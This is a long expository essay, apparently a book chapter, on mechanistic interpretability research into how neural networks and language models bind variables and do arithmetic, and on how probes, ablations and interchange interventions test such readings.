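An entry's position in a list can serve as a classical address, as long as the system can tell the ninth entry from the tenth. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 and found that models can't rely on order alone. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

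Their method makes different ways of looking up an entry lead to different answers. It uses two texts:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers run the model on both texts, then replace the vector at the last word of text A with the one from text B, at a layer where the model has computed what to look up but hasn't yet retrieved it. If the vector means "second entry", the model should answer "jam". If it means "the entry with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", "pie". If the replacement has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

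All three kinds of lookup occurred. With 20 entries, order almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were entries close to the one that order indicated, as if the vector encoded an approximate position, such as "around the ninth".

Lookup by name and lookup by pointer make up for this. Which matters more depends on word order, because these models read from left to right. When a model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't label Tim with his drink. To answer "Who loves tea?", earlier layers have to find Tim and pass a pointer to him, which later layers use to fetch the name.

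The model could also have answered "pie" in the example because the vector contains the finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed text B so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in text A. The model didn't answer "cod" after the exchange, but it did when they made the exchange one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector must therefore hold a pointer, which doesn't work in a text that lacks the word it points to.

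They summarized the lookup in a formula for the score of each entry *i*:

score = *w* × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ) + *a* (only if *i* = *l*) + *b* (only if *i* = *r*)

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the entries that order, name and pointer lead to. *N* is a bell-shaped curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is greatest for entries in the middle. The sizes of *a* and *b* depend on where *l* and *r* are in the list. As a made-up example, suppose the tenth entry is correct, σ is 3 and order adds 3.00 to the tenth entry's score. Order then adds 2.84 to the ninth entry's score, so the tenth is only about 1.2 times as probable as the ninth. If lookup by name also adds 4 to the tenth entry's score, the tenth becomes about 64 times as probable as the ninth.

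In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. An exact lookup by order scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered its score to 0.85, so the blur is part of how the model works, not just measurement noise.

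The formula describes what happens when the three signals conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to create these conflicts, because in ordinary text all three signals lead to the same entry, and the model usually gets it right. The blur may matter more in long texts. When the researchers put filler sentences between the entries, making the whole text up to 10,000 words and word fragments long, lookup by name became weaker, and order became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first entry. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

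Using several kinds of address isn't necessarily non-classical, since a database can index the same record by number and by name. Lookup by name also does well on the test, because it finds Ann wherever she is in the other text. The blurred order is harder to fit into a classical account. The model's chance of fetching Joe's drink by mistake depends on how close Joe is to Ann in the list, which wouldn't be true of a classical machine. The width of a curve predicts how much closeness matters. Limitivism leads us to expect this kind of deviation.

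### Following a chain of assignments

These experiments don't show how a network develops variables, or whether it can look up a value that is itself the name of another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer from scratch to study both questions in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025).

Each of its programs has 16 assignments and a final line containing the variable whose value the network must find. Each assignment sets a letter to either a digit or the value of an earlier letter. The network may have to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore assignments outside that chain. After training on 450,000 programs, it gave the correct value for more than 99.9 percent of new programs.

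The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 percent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent as it learned to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. The network learned to follow chains only much later, when accuracy rose to 99 percent.

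To see how the network follows them, Wu and colleagues looked at its attention heads. An attention head compares the vector at one position with those at earlier positions and copies information from the ones that match best. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* likens this to memory addressing, since information at one position can determine which position the network reads from next. The network has 12 layers with eight heads each.

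Here is a short program of the same kind:

1. k = 3
2. c = k
3. b = 8
4. q = b
5. z = q
6. What is z?

The vector at the "8" in line 3 comes to contain both the digit and the name b, which the network must have copied from the left of the equals sign. At the "b" in line 4, a head can then look for an earlier position labelled b and copy the 8 it finds there. The 8 moves through the program in this way:

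| From | To | Layers of the main heads |
|---|---|---|
| "8" in line 3 | "b" in line 4 | 6 and 7 |
| "b" in line 4 | "q" in line 5 | 7 to 9 |
| "q" in line 5 | "z" in the question | 7 to 9 |
| "z" in the question | the end of the question | 11 |

The network carries values forward because it processes each assignment before it reaches the question, whereas a person might start from z and work backwards. When the network processes lines 1 and 2, it has no information yet showing that they are irrelevant, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

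Wu and colleagues found evidence for this path by running each program a second time with a different digit at the start of the chain, then copying one vector at a time from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new digit, that vector was carrying the value. They also found separate sets of directions in the vectors for digits and for names. Exchanging only the digit part changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and exchanging only the name part did so 87 percent of the time.

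The network does well on the value and name tests, at least for the ten digits and 26 letters it saw in training. One head takes part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately. But Wu and colleagues could trace the value only partway along chains of four assignments, although the network still gets these right. Each step also tends to need later layers than the one before, so a network with 12 layers could not follow arbitrarily long chains this way, whereas a classical program could do so by repeating one instruction.

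In the position test, the network usually answers correctly wherever the chain starts, but it doesn't always use the same method. If the digit is on line 1, the old shortcut copies it in the first layers to the end of the question. Wu and colleagues found that this shortcut stayed active until the end of training and that the general method overrides it when the shortcut would give a wrong answer. Moving "b = 8" to the top of the example would therefore leave the answer unchanged but change how the network finds it.

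### Symbols for abstract rules

The variables so far have names that appear in the text. In "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe", the reader has to supply the variables. Each group has the pattern ABA, so the next item should be "ks". Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like this in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants as evidence that people process symbols.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters two complete groups and the start of a third. All the groups followed either ABA or ABB and consisted of random words and word fragments. The model completed 95 percent of them correctly. The researchers describe three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

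- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the items in a group and mark the third one as A or B, depending on which earlier item it repeats.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look back at these marks and predict whether A or B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the item in the unfinished group that has the predicted role and copy it to the output.

The best evidence for the middle step comes from a pair of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. One contains "iac ilege iac" and ends with "ks ixe", so the answer repeats the first item, "ks". The other contains "ilege iac iac" and ends with "ixe ks", so the answer repeats the second item, which is also "ks". Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If the heads represented the word "ks", the model's preference should not change.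 If they represented "B", the variable for the second item, the model should now favour "ixe", which is the answer to neither prompt. Its preference did shift toward "ixe". This is good evidence that the model holds a variable separately from its value and fetches the value later.

The evidence for the early step is less clear. The third item is always an A under the rule ABA and a B under ABB, so a mark for "this item is an A" and a mark for "this group follows ABA" would behave identically. Longer patterns could distinguish the two marks, because in them the same symbol can appear under different rules.

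To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on each kind, switching off heads in order of their measured effect, largest first. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the least effect in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to cause a comparable drop.

The same study found that the variables aren't completely abstract, as classical variables would carry no trace of their values. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model implements only an approximate version of their scheme. They suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

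Yang and colleagues later extended the study to 13 models and added analogies between strings of letters and between words. They found similar stages in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. GPT-2 models, which are older and weaker, did badly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues note that a model may use different heads for different tasks. If so, the model has several similar specialized mechanisms, whereas a classical machine would apply the same rule to letters and words.

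### When training produces symbolic mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out what leads to these mechanisms. In their main measure, a role exchange, they take the average difference between the vectors at the third item in the two patterns, add it to a new prompt, and count how often the network switches to the answer the other rule would give.

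| What they varied | Least varied training | Most varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% switched | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Rules (with 100 words) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Words that always have the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new prompts as well. But a network with 100 words and two rules handled new prompts well and still switched only 5 percent of the time, so it must have solved the task in a way that this exchange can't redirect. When every word in such a small vocabulary kept one role throughout training, the networks also failed on prompts that reversed the roles, as one would expect if they had learned facts about particular words.

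The architecture made little difference. A feedforward network with no attention heads switched in all five runs, and it did equally well on a task based on binding identifiers. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in a network's design guarantees structured representations. In these experiments, varied training data produced them instead, although nobody has yet worked out how the feedforward network implements them.

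The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama did, but neither of the other two kinds. They kept the two items of the unfinished group in separate parts of the last vector, and the rule determined which part reached the output. This requires no pointer or search through memory. The task has only two roles, so training on it did little to favor a more general mechanism.

Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy. When they trained the networks with 50 or 100 words far beyond that point, the share of switches eventually rose sharply. An inspector could therefore find no symbolic mechanism in one of these networks, then find one later in training, even though the network's test results had barely changed.

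## Working out how networks do arithmetic

Once a program has looked up the values of x and y, it often has to add them. Most people learn column addition at school. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. This method is classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's full sense, because the numeral "36" has parts in a definite order and one rule works for every column, whatever digits it contains. Researchers have worked out how several trained networks add, and none of these networks seems to use column addition.

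### Adding angles

The best-understood networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add this way with 113 in place of 12. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network eventually added nearly all the others correctly, so it hadn't just memorized answers.

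A classical program could add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Suppose the modulus, *p*, is 7 and the problem is 5 + 4, so the answer is 2. On a circle divided into seven equal steps, 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206 degrees. They add up to 463 degrees, which is a full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2.

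The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 5 and 4, the first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or −0.22, which is the cosine of 103 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

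score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The sum runs over several frequencies *k*. The frequency is the number of times the numbers go around the circle, so when *k* is 2, neighbouring numbers are two steps apart instead of one. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with two frequencies:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total |
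|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but adding a second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 on a single frequency, so the network needs several. It used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

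Nanda and colleagues found that this formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 each closely followed waves of a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced its error, measured by the quantity that training minimizes, by 70 percent.

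The network first memorized its training pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, but the waves had been growing since about pass 1,400. For most of the time in between, testing the network on new pairs would not have shown that it was learning a general method.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found two ways of adding on a circle. They call the method just described the clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. They also trained a transformer whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. This network learned a method they call the pizza, which needs no multiplication.

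The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. The network can find which pair of slices contains the midpoint by using absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions and easy for its hidden units to compute.

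The weakness of this method is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, although their sums are different. The formula for the score therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite sides:

pizza score(*c*) = Σ |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor by cutting the networks down to one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75 percent. Using only its best circle, this network solved 32.8 percent of problems, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite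 on another. The network with ordinary attention solved every problem with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

The researchers could move networks from one method to the other by adjusting how much the attention could vary. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention before they used the clock method. Some networks may combine the two.

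These two methods don't account for all the trained networks. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged their input vectors in clean circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They say this algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that lets a program break one modular sum into smaller ones.

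For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and every number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. To add 36 and 59 modulo 91, a program can add the remainders separately:

| | Remainder for 7 | Remainder for 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 10 |
| 59 | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 4 | 17, which becomes 4 |

The only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 4. This is the right answer, since 95 − 91 = 4, and no step involves a carry.

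A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this, but a wave can still give some answers higher scores than others. In the example of 5 + 4, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. This is coarse coding, as in the kinship network. McCracken and colleagues call the groups approximate cosets because they take the place of exact cosets, which are groups of numbers that share a remainder.

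McCracken and colleagues studied transformers and feedforward networks with one to four layers. They replaced the activity of individual units with fitted waves, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly.

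This unifies the two methods only at a fairly high level of description. One description may be enough to explain the general strategy, but predicting errors requires treating them as two algorithms, because the clock and pizza networks fail on different problems when each is cut down to one circle.

The unifying account also makes the networks look more classical. The program that adds remainders represents a number as a list of parts and applies the same kind of rule to each, so it is an unfamiliar symbolic program. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to learn it exactly whenever the modulus had suitable factors, but the networks often learned one frequency that divided the modulus and several that didn't, and the units for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. Limitivism predicts something like this. With a prime modulus, however, the network has no exact version of the program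 to approximate, so it resembles the program only in strategy.

More recent work has found the same waves in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures relies on the same trigonometric identities. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), models learned modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. Keeping only five frequencies in the models' hidden activity preserved their solutions, and the models needed those frequencies to perform well. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a network that adds as one part of a larger task. Its units match the predicted waves almost perfectly, and it appears to use the same circuit for the same sum written in different ways.

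### Rules of thumb and helices in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and a language model learns it from text rather than from a table of sums. Column addition is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because a carry from the last column can pass through all the others and change the first digit of the answer, as it does in 4,445 + 5,555. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that a column passes on a carry it receives when its own two digits add up to nine. Some models can't work digit by digit. Llama 3, for example, treats each number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text, so it has to produce an answer in that range all at once.

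In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 and two older models do short calculations. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two answers. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of those layers were enough for high accuracy.

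Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. In the problem 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Together with neurons for other patterns, it can single out the answer. For example, a hypothetical neuron for results ending in 8 would narrow the range to 158, 168 and 178, and a second hypothetical neuron for results between 140 and 165 would leave only 158.

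Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic, or rule of thumb. The matching was generous, because a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems that fitted the heuristic. They also switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared the models' accuracy on problems that fitted that heuristic with their accuracy on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized list of sums.

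Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that a model represents a number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward. Their helix combines several circles that repeat at different intervals. The position along the helix gives the number's size, and the position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit. In one model, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable numbers described the hidden vectors better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

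Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence that three language models use the clock algorithm. The helix is good evidence that the models represent the sum, but weaker evidence of how they compute it, because the pizza method also produces waves for the sum, with the extra factor that depends on the difference between the numbers.

The helix and the heuristics could be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to one part of a ten-step circle would look like a heuristic for the last digit, and one that responds to part of a much larger circle would look like a heuristic for a range of values. The important disagreement is whether the model first represents the sum or goes straight from patterns in the problem to possible answers.

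*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports the first view, at least for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When asked for the month five months after October, Llama adds 10 and 5 to get 15 and then converts 15 to March, rather than adding modulo 12 in one step as the small networks do. It uses the same mechanism to add hours and days, and the study traced this mechanism to 28 neurons that write waves of different periods. A collection of unrelated shortcuts would be unlikely to work like this. However, the study looked at only one model and three kinds of cycle.

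### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a network computes a single sum. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others on a particular problem, and tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

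For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- **Size:** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates one for sums ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The size path can therefore be wrong by up to four and still give the right answer. It needs more than the tens digits, though, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can total anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Column addition uses the carry to choose between them, while the model seems to use a good enough estimate.

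The model also uses the feature for "6 + 9" when no sum is written with a plus sign. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 + 9", the model gave the year as 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, similar features supplied the 9 as an intermediate result instead of the answer.

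The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only a small part of what the model does. The researchers chose their examples from these successes, so the two paths show that a model can add this way but not whether models usually do.

### How far these methods are from column addition

| Method | Intermediate results | How it reaches the answer | Where it reuses its steps |
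|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | exact digits and carries | writes one digit at a time | in every column, for numbers of any length |
| Clock and pizza | positions on circles | picks the highest score | for every pair of numbers, with one modulus |
| Heuristics | support for ranges and patterns | picks the highest score | in problems that share a pattern |
| Helix | positions along a line and on circles | picks the highest score | in Llama, for hours, days and months |
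| Two paths | a rough size and an exact last digit | finds a number that fits both | in tables, references and longer calculations |

All these methods end with a definite number, but this is weak evidence that they are classical, because any network that has to choose from a list of answers does the same. The reuse of steps is better evidence. A feature that adds 6 and 9 whether they appear in a table, a reference or a plain sum works much like a subroutine. It can be an entry in a memorized table and still be part of a classical method, because people who use column addition have also memorized the sums of single digits.

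Exactness is harder to assess. The clock network always gives the right answer, even though its waves are only approximate, because the right answer scores well above the others. A digital computer also gets exact results from approximate voltages, but it restores its signals to a clear 0 or 1 after every step. These networks select a single answer only at the end. Until then, they work with quantities that can be slightly wrong without becoming a different symbol.

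Column addition also treats each digit of a numeral separately. The circles in the clock network have no particular connection to the number ten, so nothing in its representation of 36 corresponds to the 3 or the 6. Language models are closer to column addition in this respect. A circle with ten steps separates out the last digit, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for digits in different positions, confirmed by intervention. McCoy and colleagues' equation also fitted GPT-OSS's vectors for arithmetic problems very well, but it didn't describe how the model calculates.

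The clearest sign of column addition would be a carry that passes from one column to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for carries in sums of several numbers. It assumes that a model usually adds the digits in a column correctly, so it treats a digit that is too low by one as a missing carry and a digit that is too high by one as an extra carry. But the two paths in Claude would produce the same errors without any carries. If the size path estimated 36 + 59 as 88, the answer would be 85 instead of 95, and the tens digit would be too low by one.

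*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to look for carries. A probe might find carries even in a model that worked out the answer another way, because the problem and its answer together reveal them. For example, if the tens digits being added are 3 and 5 and the answer is 95, there must have been a carry, since 3 + 5 is only 8. A stronger test would change the supposed carry inside the model and check whether only the next digit changed.

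### The model's own description of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described column addition, including the carried 1. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

The description is partly right, since both methods look up 6 + 9. They differ in the carry and in the tens digit, which the model seems to get from its estimate of the sum's size. The tracing is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carry in the part of the model that the researchers couldn't read, but the model's description is no reason to believe there is one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head". People almost always explain addition with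 carries, so the model would probably have given this explanation whatever method it used.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust such explanations in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic, and counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This standard is sensible for many purposes, but it can't identify which algorithm a model uses. Someone who believed Claude's explanation would predict 96 for 37 + 59, and would presumably be right whether or not Claude used the method it described.

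Training might improve the explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, and whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. Researchers would still have to inspect the model first, because training or grading such explanations requires knowing what the model actually does.

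Claude explained its method only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the result. But if a model writes out its steps before answering, it can use a written "carry 1" to compute the next digit. It may then actually perform column addition, with the carry stored in the text. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals by changing the written 1 to a 0 and checking whether the tens digit changes.

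## Checking that a reading of a network is right

When a model writes "carry 1", a researcher can see exactly what to change. But to change a carry inside the network, the researcher must first claim that a particular pattern of activity represents it, and that claim can be wrong even if the evidence looks strong. Probes, ablations and interventions each support a different part of the claim.

### What a probe can establish

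Suppose a probe reads a model's hidden vectors and correctly labels 95 percent of words as nouns or verbs. The model may have learned to distinguish nouns from verbs, or only the probe may have. If the vector for "dog" differs from every other word's vector, a large enough probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's own memory. If the probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, the 95 percent means little. It would be much more convincing if the probe scored only 55 percent on the random labels.

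This doesn't settle how powerful a probe should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that researchers who use probes never resolved that question. An untrained copy of the network is another useful control, as researchers showed when they extracted state machines from random transformers.

Even with both controls, a probe shows only that information is present. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one unit is added to a language model. The unit's activity is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from this unit, but the unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes.

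### What an ablation can establish

An ablation does test whether a part matters, but it can be misleading about what the part computes. The hand-made network for "exactly one of two statements is true" is a good example. Its first hidden unit turns on when at least one statement is true. With that unit silenced, the network gives these outputs:

| *p*, *q* | Correct output | Output without the first hidden unit |
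|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.000 |

The network now fails in exactly the two cases where one statement is true and the other false. The unit is just as active when both are true, so it does not detect "exactly one", although someone who saw only these errors would probably conclude that it does.

An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Other parts of a language model can compensate for one that has been removed, and the choice of threshold can create or hide an effect, as the dispute over the logic network showed. Removing random parts of the same size for comparison helps.

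### Swapping values between two inputs

To find out what a part computes, researchers can put a different value into it and check whether the output changes correctly. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, every change to the algorithm's variables must have a counterpart in the network with the same effect. A test has four steps:

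1. State a candidate algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Say which part of the network holds each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of one such part from the second run into the first, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the candidate algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. Its intermediate variable is the sum of the first two. A researcher thinks that a certain hidden unit holds this sum, and runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 7 + 1 + 5. In the algorithm, replacing 2 + 3 with 7 + 1 changes the first answer from 9 to 8 + 4, or 12. The researcher therefore copies the unit's activity from the second run into the first. The result depends on what the unit contributes:

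| What the unit contributes | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| the sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| the first number only | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| the complete sum | 13 |
| nothing | 9 |

Only the candidate algorithm predicts 12. A probe would have had trouble separating these cases because the sums are correlated. A single swap can still produce the predicted output by chance, so researchers make many swaps and report how often the output matches the prediction, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

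If 80 percent of swaps work, the candidate algorithm may be slightly wrong for every input, or exactly right for four-fifths of the inputs and useless for the rest. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into those that the algorithm explains and those that it doesn't.

A perfect score also leaves part of the reading untested, because the usual test compares only final outputs. If an algorithm adds four numbers one at a time, replacing the first running total should also change the second, which requires a separate check.

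### Variables spread over several units

A network can represent a variable across several units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-made network that takes two pairs of inputs and determines whether both pairs match or neither does. One hidden unit is active if the first input is larger than the second, and another if the second is larger than the first. Neither unit alone represents "the first pair matches", which is true when the two units have equal activity.

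In trained networks, each variable usually doesn't have its own set of units. Geiger and others couldn't find the variables in any set of units in a network trained on this task. They found the variables after rotating the hidden vector, which means describing the same vector with new coordinates that each combine several units.

Researchers now usually find such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Each swap rotates both hidden vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and rotates the result back before the network continues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

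This solves a real problem, but the researcher no longer says in advance where the variable is. The procedure looks for any place where the test succeeds, and the test may succeed there for the wrong reason.

### An old worry about implementation

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone searched for rotations. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Suppose a simple machine goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock is in a slightly different physical condition at noon, at one minute past and at two minutes past. Call the first and third conditions "A" and the second "B", and the rock has run the program. (Kolen's objection to extracted state machines is similar, since it also turns on how an observer divides up the states.)

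David Chalmers replied that the labels must also fit what would have happened under different conditions. A machine given a different input would have gone to a different state, and nobody has shown that the rock would. He also required the object to have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Swap tests seem to address both requirements, because they change one part and observe the effect.

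Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that passing the swap test isn't enough to show that a reading is right if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Under a few further assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that makes the algorithm pass the test. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors and that every possible answer has some hidden vector that produces it.

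Under the first assumption, a hidden vector identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the value that any variable would have for that input. If the second assumption also holds, the map can look up a hidden vector that makes the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires after a swap, almost regardless of the steps the network itself takes.

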